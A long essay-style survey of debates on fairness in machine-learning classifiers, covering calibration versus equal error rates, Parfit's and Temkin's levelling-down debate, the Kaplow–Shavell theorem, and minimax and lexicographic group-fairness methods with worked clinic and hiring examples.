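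The same objection applies to Long's claim that Filbert faced a 20% risk, since that figure is the share of all Bs that are wrong. But Long's argument depends only on the claim that Filbert's grade would have been the same in the other section, so the figure doesn't have to be his personal risk.

In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro (2024) tries to rescue Holm's idea by asking what would have happened if a person's race or sex had been different. In a simplified example, a law school admits applicants with predicted grades of at least 3.7. A white man with a college average of 3.5 and an admission test score of 150 has a predicted grade of 3.8, so he gets in. A Black woman who is equally able and conscientious has an average of 3.0 and a score of 145, because of the effects of her race and sex. Her predicted grade is 3.5, so the school rejects her. If only ability and conscientiousness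 give applicants a claim to a place, the two had equal claims and the school treated them unequally.

Castro regards unequal error rates as evidence of this kind of influence, not as unfair in themselves. Judging fairness by the influence itself also has a drawback, since only lotteries satisfied counterfactual fairness in the admissions simulation by Corbett-Davies and colleagues.

### Hiring without an algorithm

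Long and Hedden reject equal error rates but defend calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen challenges their defense of calibration with an example about hiring. A job has 500 male and 500 female applicants. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. Among both men and women, a hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

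| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| **FPR** | 10% | 10% |
| **FNR** | 10% | 10% |
| **PPV** | 84% | 27% |

The committee's judgements are not calibrated, because a man it considers qualified is three times as likely to actually be qualified as a woman it considers qualified. But the committee would judge any applicant the same way if their sex were different. Researchers who test for bias by sending out identical applications under male and female names would find none. To be calibrated, the committee would have to treat men more favourably than women with identical applications.

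Lippert-Rasmussen presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: a lack of calibration is not unfair in hiring, it is unfair in sentencing, and the two settings do not differ in this respect. Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that we should judge the two settings alike, and less confidently suggests giving up the claim about sentencing. That would make it acceptable, at least in principle, to give up calibration to equalise error rates. But the later version of the argument, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), leaves open whether equal error rates are the right criterion.

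The hiring and grading examples seem to support opposite conclusions because their evidence differs, although neither decision maker considers group membership. In the hiring case, qualified men and qualified women look equally good to the committee, so ignoring sex gives equal error rates. In the corrected grading case, papers that look alike to the teacher are equally likely to deserve an A, so ignoring the section gives calibration. Imperfect evidence usually cannot have both properties when base rates differ. Both procedures may seem fair simply because they ignore the group, not because they satisfy either statistical criterion.

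Hedden discusses a similar conflict. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. The algorithm can be calibrated only if it takes into account which room a person is in. If fairness can't require both calibration and ignoring group membership, Hedden is inclined to keep calibration. In the hiring case, this would mean favouring men over women with identical applications, which is the kind of bias researchers look for.

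### Gaps as a warning sign

Unequal error rates can be a reason to suspect unfairness without being unfair in themselves. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) takes this view of differences between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants, but half the false negative rate for white defendants. A difference like this suggests that the data may be biased or that the tool may add to an earlier injustice.

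Hedden's coins do not refute this view, even though the ratios are 3 in room A and 1 in room B. A warning sign can be useful despite some false alarms, and Hedden agrees that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends on what error rates a fair tool would produce. With base rates like those in ProPublica's data, Camp's result implies that an ordinary calibrated score must have substantial error gaps. A gap in such data is therefore weak evidence of unfairness unless it is larger than we would expect from the base rates.

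Hellman also argues that calibration is the wrong measure of fairness, because it concerns what to believe about people and fairness concerns how to treat them. Long's discussion of thresholds suggests the reply that false beliefs about risk can lead directly to unequal treatment. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but a 60% risk for Black defendants, and judges who don't know this detain everyone with an 8. Then 40% of the Black defendants with that score are detained needlessly, compared with 20% of the white ones.

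Hellman's preferred remedy is greater accuracy. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants. A tool that took race into account could use housing only for the defendants for whom it is informative. Hellman argues that American law allows more use of race in this way than many developers think.

Lazar and Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that when a model performs worse for a systematically disadvantaged group, the model itself can be open to moral criticism, apart from any harm its use causes. Hedden's rooms are not a counterexample, since neither room is a disadvantaged group. The criticism seems strongest when developers could easily have improved the model, for instance by collecting the same data about the group that they already had about others.

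But "performs worse" can have several meanings. Whether COMPAS performs worse for a group, for example, depends on whether false positives or false negatives matter more. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that neither statistical criteria nor Lazar and Stone's theory of predictive justice can fully explain some judgements about fairness. It compares two algorithms that seem morally different even though both follow crime patterns and spread harm unevenly between groups in an unjust society.

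### When equality would harm everyone

In the clinic example, the least harmful way to equalise the FPRs still left both groups worse off. If Long and Hedden are right, fairness gives the clinic no reason to accept any of this harm. Hellman's view would support checking the clinic's data and improving its predictions, but making the predictions less useful would not correct biased data or past injustice. Nor would it answer Lazar and Stone's criticism, since the disadvantaged group would get worse decisions than before. Castro's approach could count against the change, because a patient's test would depend directly on their group.

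Grant's criterion has different implications in different settings. If a court knows every defendant's real risk, a single threshold satisfies the criterion, which then does not conflict with efficiency. But if patients qualify for a medical test by being sick, that is already a fact when the clinic decides. Sick people should then have the same chance of a test in both groups, and so should healthy people, so the clinic's single threshold would be unfair.

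Loi and colleagues would also call the clinic's rule unfair if the groups were socially salient and sick patients were the ones who deserved a test. But they present their principle as a condition of fair procedure, not a rule that overrides everything else. They accept that the procedure with the most just outcomes can be unfair to some groups.

Broome weighs fairness against the good of satisfying claims. Giving the kidney to neither patient would satisfy their claims equally, but he would still give it to one of them. For the same reason, he prefers a lottery that gives each patient a 50% chance over one that gives each a 49% chance and may waste the kidney, although both lotteries are equally fair. Someone who accepts Holm's use of the theory can therefore believe that the clinic's single threshold is unfair but that the clinic should still keep it.

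## Is it wrong to level down for the sake of equality?

Broome would not waste the kidney, even though wasting it would treat the two patients equally. Many people would go further and say there is nothing good about wasting it. Critics of error-rate parity often say the same about rules that hurt one group and help none. Parfit (1995) calls this the levelling-down objection in *Equality or Priority?*.

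### The objection, step by step

Parfit aims the objection at telic egalitarians, who hold that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Inequality can also have bad effects, such as envy or some people being in the power of others, but telic egalitarians object to it even when it has none. They would regret an inequality between two peoples on opposite sides of an ocean who had never heard of each other.

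The argument against them has five steps:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it is always good in one way, however it happens.
2. Levelling down removes inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.
3. So if inequality is bad in itself, levelling down is good in one way.
4. But nothing can be better in any way if it is better for no one.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

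Suppose half of a population is blind. Blinding the other half would be levelling down, because it would benefit no one. Moving one eye from each sighted person to a blind person would help the blind, so it would not be levelling down. Parfit is inclined to accept such a policy for newborn twins.

Telic egalitarians usually value well-being as well as equality, so they can agree that blinding people would be monstrous. But as Brown (2003) points out in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, they cannot deny that it may make things better in at least one way. They can therefore accept an opponent's claim that levelling down is wrong without giving up their view.

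Step 2 could fail if inequality were bad in itself for the people at the bottom. But Parfit thinks no plausible theory of well-being implies that a person's life would go better if strangers whose existence had no effect on that person were just as badly off.

Parfit finds the objection forceful but not decisive. Someone who accepts it can adopt what he calls the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, badly off people have a stronger claim to our help because of how badly off they are, whether or not anyone else is better off. Parfit compares them to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. The Priority View therefore gives no reason to blind the sighted.

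### Can anything be better if it is better for no one?

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin attacks step 4, which he calls the Slogan. The Slogan supports the objection only if it means that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone in some respect. Temkin thinks the same principle lies behind the common view among economists that it is irrational to pass up a change that helps some people and hurts none.

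One of his counterexamples comes from Parfit's earlier work. A generation can use up its resources and have children now, or save resources and have children a few years later. The first policy is slightly better for the parents, but their children have much worse lives than the later children would have had. Most people think the first policy is worse, yet it is worse for nobody, because the children born under it would otherwise never have lived. A defender of the Slogan can limit it to choices that do not affect who exists. The choice of a classifier usually does not affect who exists, so this example gives little support to error-rate parity.

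Temkin's second counterexample is harder to avoid. It compares two afterlives. In the first, saints and murderers fare as they deserve. In the second, the saints do just as well as in the first, but the murderers do even better than the saints. The second is worse for nobody, but many people would think it worse because it is unjust. Broome replies that the injustice is bad for the saints. Temkin then removes the saints. If only murderers exist, and they enjoy undeserved bliss forever, the injustice is not bad for anyone. Broome thinks there is no injustice there, because desert only determines how people should fare relative to each other. Temkin answers that desert has an absolute side too, which is why a punishment can be too harsh even if everyone receives it.

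Parfit rejects the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but he still thinks the example counts against step 4. He rejects retribution because it seems to require a kind of free will that makes no sense to him. The fact that retribution benefits nobody would not be a sufficient reason to reject it, so it is unclear why a lack of benefit should be a sufficient reason to reject equality.

Temkin also argues that no standard theory of well-being makes the Slogan the objection to egalitarianism that its users want. If people benefit from having their deepest wishes satisfied, levelling down can benefit those who most want equality. If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, egalitarians can claim that equality is one of them. In both cases the Slogan could be true without refuting egalitarianism. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (2005) defends the Slogan as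 a plausible moral principle and argues that Temkin is wrong to think it conflicts with freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights.

Parfit and Temkin disagree about how much the objection depends on the Slogan. Temkin says that without the Slogan, people who make the objection are merely pointing out what egalitarians believe and insisting that it is false. Parfit thinks the objection is more convincing than the Slogan. On his view, someone can find it incredible that blinding people would be good in any way, even if they have no general principle that explains why.

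Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some are. He would still not blind anyone, because he thinks equality is only one of the things that matter. Parfit calls egalitarians "moderate" if they think that levelling down is never better overall, and defends them against the charge that their view is trivial. To see how such a view can work, suppose a population has two halves, and we score each outcome by average well-being minus 0.4 times the gap between the halves.

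| Well-being of the two halves | Average | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 and 200 | 150 | 100 | 110 |
| 70 and 200 | 135 | 130 | 83 |

The second outcome scores higher than the first despite its inequality, but the third does not, although its average is much higher. Levelling down never improves the score. Raising one half by 10 adds 5 to the average and at most 4 to the penalty, so the score always rises when some people gain and nobody loses.

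### Which inequality do equal error rates remove?

Temkin's defence of equality concerns how well people's lives go, so it does not automatically extend to error rates. In the clinic where even the least harmful equal-FPR rule made both groups worse off, the gap between them in expected harm per person grew from 0.17 to 0.33. Unless group A was better off in other ways, a telic egalitarian would have no reason to see that change as an improvement in any respect.

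Replacing the classifier with a coin toss for half of group A, as in the earlier example, is closer to blinding the sighted. It raised that group's error rate from 10% to 30%, the same as in group B. But telic egalitarians compare people rather than groups, and making groups equal can increase inequality between people. With 100 people in each group, the change raises the number of people who get a wrong decision from 40 to 60. The chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen people gets a wrong decision rises from about 32% to 42%.

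A defender of error-rate parity therefore needs a reason to care about equality between groups, and about equal error rates in particular. In *Egalitarian Machine Learning*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan (2023) treat "fairness" in machine learning as a placeholder for various egalitarian concerns. They assess fairness measures both as formal versions of egalitarian ideas and as claims about what fairness demands. A measure could capture an egalitarian idea exactly even if fairness does not require what that idea recommends.

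According to Weerts and colleagues, equalised odds assumes that people with the same true outcome are, on average, equally deserving of the decision, whichever group they belong to. Demographic parity assumes that the groups are equally deserving whatever the true outcomes. Neither assumption concerns how good the decisions should be, so both constraints allow levelling down.

### A duty instead of a better outcome

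Parfit distinguishes telic egalitarians from deontic egalitarians, who think we should sometimes aim for equality but not because equal outcomes are better. Deontic egalitarians may believe, for instance, that people have a right to equal shares, or that an official who treats people differently without good reason wrongs them. Sune Holm, who applied Broome's theory to classifiers, reads error-rate parity as a deontic demand on how institutions treat people.

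This answers the objection as Parfit states it. Suppose a flood destroys a hospital's best records on group A, and the hospital's predictions for that group become as poor as those for group B. A telic egalitarian who cared about error rates would have to say this is good in one way, but a deontic egalitarian can say it is simply bad, because nobody has treated anyone more fairly.

But the clinic, unlike a flood, makes a choice, so a duty can apply to it. If it has a duty to equalise its FPRs, it must make a change that leaves both groups worse off. The deontic reading therefore avoids the strange claim about value but doesn't answer the practical complaint unless we also specify when the duty applies. Parfit's discussion suggests three possibilities, which have very different consequences for classifiers.

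The duty might be to avoid favouritism. Parfit notes that if this is our only reason to distribute things equally, and our honest attempt happens to produce an unequal result, we have no reason to correct it. A clinic that applies one threshold to accurate risk estimates has not favoured anyone, so it has done this duty, however unequal its error rates are.

Alternatively, equal rates might be right in themselves, and the clinic might owe them to its patients. The healthy members of group A who take needless tests have the most obvious complaint about the single threshold. But before the tests, nobody knows which of them are healthy, and each person in the group with a 20% risk is better off being tested. If the clinic asked them, they would all have reason to waive their right to equal rates.

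Finally, badly served people may have a claim to the treatment that others get, but no claim that others be treated worse. Parfit says this version avoids every form of the objection, but it also gives up strict parity. A clinic that can use group membership and has enough tests for everyone can already give each group the best available rule, so nobody has a claim that equal rates would satisfy. People could still have such a claim if capacity is limited or the rule must be group-blind, because an equality constraint can then help a group.

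Holm also relates the deontic reading to a proposal to judge automated decisions from behind a veil of ignorance, where people choose rules without knowing which group they belong to. In the clinic example, a patient behind the veil would choose the single threshold whatever the odds of belonging to either group, because both groups do better under it.

### When might levelling down be justified?

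*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* uses cancer screening to distinguish two effects an equality constraint can have. In its example, a system misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first flag more of the Black patients the system is unsure about. This finds more cancers but also leads to more needless scans, so they stop when further scans would not be worthwhile. If a gap remains, they can close it by removing flags from some white patients, whose cancers then go undiagnosed.

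The second step doesn't benefit Black patients, and the developers could have taken the first step without it. That would change if there were too few scans for everyone, because the developers could then give the white patients' places to Black patients.

The paper gives four grounds for rejecting levelling down. The clearest is that it needlessly harms the better-served group in areas such as medicine, where good predictions are valuable in themselves. But this objection applies only when errors hurt the people they are made about. If a court levelled down by missing more of the dangerous white defendants, those defendants would benefit, even if their victims were harmed.

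Another objection to levelling down is based on what it expresses. The paper argues that it shows a lack of equal concern for the affected groups, weakens solidarity and contributes to stigma. Imagine a town that closes its whites-only swimming pool because a court has ordered it to admit Black residents. Black and white residents now have equal access to pools, but by closing the pool the town tells Black residents that their white neighbours would rather not swim than swim with them. An engineer who equalises two error rates may have no such attitude, so this objection depends more than the first on who levels down and why.

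The third objection to levelling down is that it falls short of the aims of equality law and of algorithmic fairness research, which is supposed to improve life for disadvantaged people. It also wastes the opportunity created by public interest in algorithmic fairness. This objection depends on what developers could have done instead, and is strongest when they could have collected better data for the same effort.

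Finally, the paper argues that levelling down conflicts with many theories of distributive justice, including the Priority View, pluralist forms of egalitarianism and sufficientarianism, which holds that what matters is whether everyone has enough. These theories disagree about why levelling down is bad. Temkin's pluralism, for example, implies that it is bad overall but better in one respect, because it reduces inequality. In the paper's view, developers have unintentionally adopted a much stricter egalitarianism, which it calls "strict egalitarianism by default", because the gap between groups is much easier to measure than people's welfare.

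The paper also considers whether levelling down could serve social change. Once influential people also suffer from bad predictions, they might demand better records for everyone. Hardt and colleagues make a similar argument about incentives. If this pressure works, the worse-served group eventually gains, so the policy as a whole is not levelling down.

Few developers have the evidence this argument requires. Suppose levelling down causes 20 extra missed cancers a year in group A for three years, and the resulting pressure leads to better data that save ten people in group B every year afterwards. The policy would then take six more years to save as many people as it had harmed. It would never do so if patients in group A did not notice their screening had got worse, or could not persuade the hospital to improve it. The paper concludes that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice,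 and that the field does not currently take the measurements needed to justify it.

### Harm and social standing

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen proposes dropping parity and looking at harm directly. Indirect discrimination here means an algorithm ignores group membership but uses other features that put one group at a disadvantage. Thomsen argues that when this is morally bad, it is bad because it causes harm.

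Thomsen considers three kinds of parity. One requires the algorithm to flag the same share of each group, another requires the same accuracy, and the third requires the same balance between false positives and false negatives among the errors in each group. Equal FPRs and equal FNRs count as more specific versions of the second. Thomsen raises levelling-down objections to all of them. To illustrate the problem with the third, suppose an algorithm makes 10 false positives and 10 false negatives in one group, and 5 false positives and 15 false negatives in another. Adding 10 false positives in the second group would make the balance equal, but it would harm ten more people and help no one.

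Some cases seem to count against the harm-based account. If an algorithm is bound to make a certain number of errors, moving them from one group to another seems to redistribute harm without adding any, yet it may still seem wrong to place most of them on a disadvantaged group. Thomsen replies that the same error can harm some people and groups more than others. For example, a defendant with savings who spends a week in jail might lose a week's wages, while one without savings might lose a job and a home. If the second loss is three times as bad, moving ten needless detentions from defendants with savings to defendants without them adds as much harm as detaining 20 more defendants with savings.

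Like Long's point about communities where many harmless people are already in jail, this gives the court a reason to lower the FPR among poor defendants, but not to make the rates equal. Their FPR might even end up below everyone else's.

Relational egalitarians object to both parity and a simple count of harms. They care about whether people can live together as equals, without some groups ranking above others. In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, Kong (2025) argues that most research on fair machine learning asks only how a system distributes benefits and burdens. For example, ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS assumes that the burden of false flags should fall equally on Black and white defendants. Kong accepts that distribution matters, but thinks looking only at distribution cannot explain what is wrong with a system that spreads stereotypes or treats some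 groups as if they did not exist.

Kong draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's distinction between isolated unfairness and lasting social hierarchies. A single act of discrimination against someone with green eyes does not create a hierarchy, because institutions do not keep repeating it. A relational egalitarian can therefore be troubled by false flags that add to the stigma of being Black, but not by the errors in Hedden's randomly assigned rooms.

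On this approach, whether levelling down is wrong depends on the case. Closing a gap in error rates might remove a mark of low status, or it might be like closing the swimming pool. In the clinic example, it is hard to see how patients in group B would gain standing from a needless extra test, or patients in group A from a missed diagnosis.

### Separate thresholds and lotteries

Even when equal error rates benefit someone, the separate thresholds and lotteries that designers use to achieve them may be objectionable. Weerts and colleagues argue that whether the resulting distribution is fair depends on what caused the original inequality, how the decision affects people, and what moral claim they have to its benefits.

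Suppose an employer interviews applicants whose predicted appraisal score is at least 70. Because managers are biased, women receive scores ten points lower than equally able men. A threshold of 60 for women would treat equally able people alike. Read literally, formal equality of opportunity forbids this threshold because it depends on sex. But the threshold corrects a measurement error, and the employer gets better employees.

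The scores might instead be accurate, with women less qualified because they had fewer chances to gain experience. Following earlier work, Weerts and colleagues call this "life's bias". A lower threshold for women could still be justified as compensation, since they assume that every applicant in their example would benefit from an interview. But this justification would not apply in medicine. They describe a preventive treatment with severe side effects, which helps people who would get the disease and harms people who wouldn't. If poverty has raised one group's risk, a higher threshold for that group would not compensate its members, because it would deny them treatment they need. A lower threshold for the other group would not compensate them either, and would expose healthy people to side effects.

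A lottery is often a fair way to allocate something that people cannot share, such as Broome's kidney. Parfit also gives this as an example of purely procedural justice, where fairness requires only that everyone has an equal chance. In the post-processing lottery, however, there may be no shortage. The designer could give every patient the decision that suits their risk, and uses a lottery only to make one group's decisions less accurate, so nobody receives what the losers give up.

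### What everyone would prefer

Giving parity only a little weight doesn't avoid the cases behind the levelling-down objection, as Kaplow and Shavell (2001) prove in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. Their theorem concerns methods that give each possible state of the world a score. A method is "welfarist" if the score depends only on how well off each person is, as measured by that person's own preferences. If a method isn't welfarist, and its score changes smoothly with the amount of some good, it will sometimes rank one state above another that everyone prefers.

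The proof starts with a scoring method *F* that is not welfarist. There must then be two states *x* and *y* that are equally good for every person, but with *F*(*x*) > *F*(*y*). Giving everyone in *y* a small extra amount *ε* of something they all want produces a new state, *y*ε, which everyone prefers to both *y* and *x*. But if *ε* is small enough, *F*(*y*ε) stays close enough to *F*(*y*) to remain below *F*(*x*), so the method ranks *x* above *y*ε even though everyone prefers *y*ε.

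A hypothetical clinic shows how this applies to error rates. As before, a missed case does 9 units of harm and a needless test does 1, so a patient with a 10% risk faces the same expected harm with or without a test.

| Risk | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 180 |
| 10% | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 |

If the clinic tests only the people at 50%, the FPR is 10% in both groups (20 out of 200). If it also tests the people at 10%, the FPR in group A rises to 55%, although nobody's expected harm changes. Suppose a health ministry scores policies by total welfare minus 20 times the gap in FPRs. The gap under the second policy is 0.45, so the ministry prefers the first by 9 points. If the second policy also shortened waiting times, which is worth 0.01 units to each of the 450 patients, every patient would prefer it. But the ministry would still choose the first, because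 the total gain of 4.5 units is smaller than the 9-point penalty.

The theorem applies to far more than error rates. In a reply to critics, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) give the examples of rewarding people by merit and making the punishment fit the crime. Anyone who gives either principle weight beyond its effects on people is in the same position as the ministry. This would not embarrass Temkin, because he already thinks that an afterlife can be worse even if some people prefer it and nobody minds.

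The theorem also doesn't show how much people lose. Under the ministry's formula, it will never give up more than 20 units of total welfare for equal rates, because the gap cannot exceed 1. Giving parity less weight would lower this limit. A law that required equal rates however much welfare was lost would set no such limit.

The theorem does not apply to equality of well-being. The score that subtracted 0.4 times the gap in well-being is welfarist, because it depends only on how well off people are, and it never goes against a unanimous preference. A similar formula for error rates cannot be welfarist, because error rates can change without anyone becoming better or worse off.

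In a comment under the same title, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept the result for a single society, where each person's preferences are fixed. But they point out that social choice theorists use "welfarism" in a stronger sense, which also requires a method to use the same formula in every society, whatever its members prefer. To rule out methods that change their formula, the proof would need further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence. Transitivity means that if one policy is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Independence is roughly the idea that the ranking of two policies should not depend on facts about anything else.

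This allows a country's history to affect policy. A ministry could give extra weight to the well-being of group B in a country that had enslaved its members, and equal weight to everyone in a country that had not. In each country it would look only at well-being, and it would never choose a policy that everyone disliked. Kaplow and Shavell agree, but reply that most defenders of fairness want facts other than welfare to affect decisions within a single society. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem covers every view of that kind, and they also find the further assumptions compelling.

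### Uses of parity that escape the theorem

A ministry can avoid the theorem by using parity only to break ties. In the last example, it would choose equal FPRs if every patient was indifferent between the two policies, but would choose the other policy if that shortened waiting times by even a second. The theorem does not apply because the ministry's ranking no longer changes smoothly.

Exact ties are rare, but a tie-breaker can also settle choices between efficient rules that favour different groups. When a clinic has too few tests, many ways of dividing them are efficient, and the clinic could choose the one with the smallest gap in error rates. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) defends a role for fairness within the limits of the Pareto principle. Chang also examines whether policy makers should ignore objectionable preferences, such as antisocial ones, which could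 affect which rules count as efficient. If some members of group A wanted group B to have bad predictions, a rule that harmed both groups would no longer be worse by everyone's standards.

Using parity in this way has a cost in consistency, as three invented rules show.

| Rule | Harm to group A | Harm to group B | Gap in FPRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 20 points |
| Y | 12 | 12 | 5 points |
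| Z | 5 | 15 | 10 points |

X dominates Y because it does less harm to both groups. Neither X nor Z dominates the other, so a clinic with all three options would choose Z for its smaller gap. If X became unavailable, Y would also be efficient, and the clinic would have to switch from Z to Y even though it had not chosen X. Compared in pairs, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so the ranking is not transitive. Someone who uses parity to choose from a fixed list of efficient rules may not mind this. It is a more serious problem for a regulator that has to explain why two clinics with slightly different options ended up with very different rules.

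The theorem also doesn't apply to parity if unequal treatment itself makes people worse off. A high false positive rate might lower a group's standing, as relational egalitarians fear, or lead its members to avoid hospitals. The ministry can then count these effects as part of people's welfare and equalize error rates to improve it.

In the clinic where equal FPRs hurt both groups, harm rose by 200 units among the 1,000 members of group A and by 50 units among the 1,200 members of group B. One unit is the harm done by a needless test. Equal rates would make both groups better off on average if the gap in FPRs itself harmed each member of A by more than 0.2 units and each member of B by more than about 0.04. If the gap hurt only group A, equal rates could help A at B's expense, and neither rule would dominate. For every individual to gain, the gap would have to harm some patients in group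 A more than a needless test would, because those who lost a worthwhile test were each 1 unit worse off.

The ministry would also need to know which gap in error rates people mind. Equalising the clinic's false positive rates widened the gap in false negative rates, and patients might resent missed diagnoses more than needless tests.

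## How can error gaps be narrowed without needless loss?

A designer who cares about badly served groups can drop strict equality and choose an aim that requires a loss only when somebody gains from it. Researchers have proposed several such aims. The two groups from the post-processing lottery are a useful test for all of them. Each group has 1,000 members, half of whom have the property, and the classifier makes 200 errors in each. Group A has 50 false positives and 150 false negatives, and group B has the reverse. Equalised odds would raise the total to 250 errors in each group.

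### Minimising the worst group's harm

Minimax group fairness looks at whichever group suffers the most harm and makes that harm as small as possible. If *H*g(*h*) is the harm per member that rule *h* does to group *g*, the designer chooses the *h* with the lowest value of

max over groups *g* of *H*g(*h*).

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* showed that no group does better under a rule that gives all groups the same harm than under the paper's minimax rule, which makes the worst-off group's harm as small as possible. In the test case, a designer who measures harm by counting errors leaves the classifier unchanged, because no way of using it makes fewer than 200 errors in either group, so the gaps in false positives and false negatives remain.

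*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) computes the minimax rule as a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator gives each group a weight, and the learner trains the model with the lowest weighted error. The regulator then raises the weights of the groups with the most errors, and the two repeat this many times. The final rule picks one of the trained models at random for each decision. With four groups, about 7,000 rounds are enough to bring the worst group's error within one percentage point of the lowest possible. This assumes the learner always finds the best model for the given weights, which is realistic for linear regression, but for most classifiers the learner has to approximate.

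The method can decide a case without using the person's group, and the groups can overlap. Diana and colleagues used it on the COMPAS data, grouping people by both race and sex. The worst group's error was about 32.5%, and some groups had errors as low as 29.5%. An algorithm that equalised the errors gave every group an error of 38% or 39%. Both results were measured on the training data. They also overstate how much equalising has to raise errors. Diana and colleagues describe another way to do it, in which the designer starts from the minimax rule and adds errors to the other groups until they match the worst one. Every group's error would then have been roughly 32.5%.

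### Who counts as a group

The result of a minimax method depends heavily on how the designer defines the groups. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* predicts deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes, and divides patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they died. Accuracy within a group is therefore the true positive rate for patients who died or the true negative rate for survivors, so the method minimises the highest error rate of either kind.

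| | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Equal numbers from each group | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then post-processing for equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

Simply training the model on equal numbers of patients from each group achieved most of the improvement. Post-processing narrowed the gap further but did not help the group with the highest error rate. The minimax rule made 133 more errors per 1,000 patients than ordinary training. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a dying patient than to raise a false alarm, which the minimax calculation leaves out.

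In the test case, applying minimax to groups divided by outcome gives the same result as equalised odds, which minimax was supposed to avoid. The four error rates are 10% and 30% in group A, and 30% and 10% in group B. The lowest possible maximum is 25%, and reaching it requires an FPR and an FNR of 25% in both groups. Once again, everyone whose treatment changes has worse prospects than before.

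### Ties and the second-worst group

A minimax rule can be wasteful, because only the worst group's harm matters. Suppose a miss is twice as bad as a false positive. The original classifier then does 350 units of harm in group A and 250 in group B, and nothing can reduce the harm in A. If the designer cancelled 80 flags at random in group B, 60 more people with the property would go unflagged and 20 fewer people would be falsely flagged, so harm in B would rise to 350. Both rules are minimax, because the maximum is 350 either way, but the second does more harm to B without helping A.

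Tanji and colleagues state that minimax rules are always efficient if the groups' losses are convex, meaning that a mixture of two models never does worse than the average of the two. The example shows that convexity is not enough, since the expected harm of a lottery between rules is convex. The statement is true if a mixture of two different models always does strictly better than their average. There is then only one minimax rule, and no rule can dominate it, because a rule that did would also be minimax. The models in their experiments have this property.

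There are several ways to break the ties. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* considers only efficient rules. Diana and colleagues choose the minimax rule with the fewest errors overall. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing the minimax rule that is best for the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on. All three would leave group B at 250 in the example.

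They can select different rules when there are more groups. Suppose one minimax rule gives three equally large groups error rates of 30%, 28% and 5%, and another gives them 30%, 20% and 18%. The first makes fewer errors overall, but the lexicographic method selects the second because 20% is less than 28%. Both rules are efficient, so the choice between them depends on how much priority the second-worst group should have.

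The lexicographic method can be very sensitive to small mistakes. In an example from Diana and colleagues, with a small number filled in, one model has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% for three groups, and another has 50.2%, 0% and 50%. Only the first is minimax, so the method chooses it. But if the designer overestimates the lowest possible maximum by 0.1 points, an even lottery between the models becomes acceptable, and the error rates become 50.1%, 25% and 25%. Diana and colleagues therefore define an approximate version that tolerates small errors at each step.

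Many people would prefer the lottery anyway. It raises the first group's error rate by a tenth of a point and halves the second group's. Minimax and lexicographic rules rule out that trade because they give absolute priority to the worst-off group, however small it is and however little it gains. In the intensive care data, the smallest of the eight groups contained 0.4% of the patients. One remedy is Diana and colleagues' second algorithm, which sets a limit on group error slightly above the minimax value and minimises total errors within it.

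### Choosing among efficient rules

Balashankar and colleagues compare each group with its own potential. They first train a separate model for each group to estimate the highest accuracy it could have. A group's shortfall is

1 − (actual accuracy / highest accuracy).

One approach is to choose, among the efficient rules, the one that makes the groups' shortfalls from their benchmarks most equal. In practice, this means adding the size and variance of the shortfalls to the training loss, and raising a group's benchmark whenever the joint model beats it. Both groups in the test case already reach 80%, the best they can do, so the classifier again stays as it is.

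On the Adult income data, accuracy rose in all four subgroups of sex and race, including from 89.0% to 93.5% in the first and from 78.4% to 79.7% in the fourth. Measured inequality between subgroups also rose, from 0.199 to 0.250. These results need caution because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The reported overall accuracy is 67.8%, lower than in any subgroup. The overall FPR and FNR also add up to about 1 for every method tested, as they would for a coin toss.

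A more basic problem with the benchmark is that it doesn't measure whether the data are good enough. Balashankar and colleagues mention a study of over 4,000 emergency patients in which no symptom predicted heart attacks in white women, while several did in white men. A classifier trained on such data might be no better than chance for white women, yet their shortfall would be zero because the data allowed nothing better.

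The bilevel method of Tanji and colleagues lets the designer choose which gap to reduce. The lower level trains a model to minimise a weighted sum of the groups' losses, which gives an efficient model for any positive weights. The upper level adjusts the weights to make the chosen measure of unfairness as small as possible. The designer can therefore pursue equalised odds, for example, but only as far as efficient models allow.

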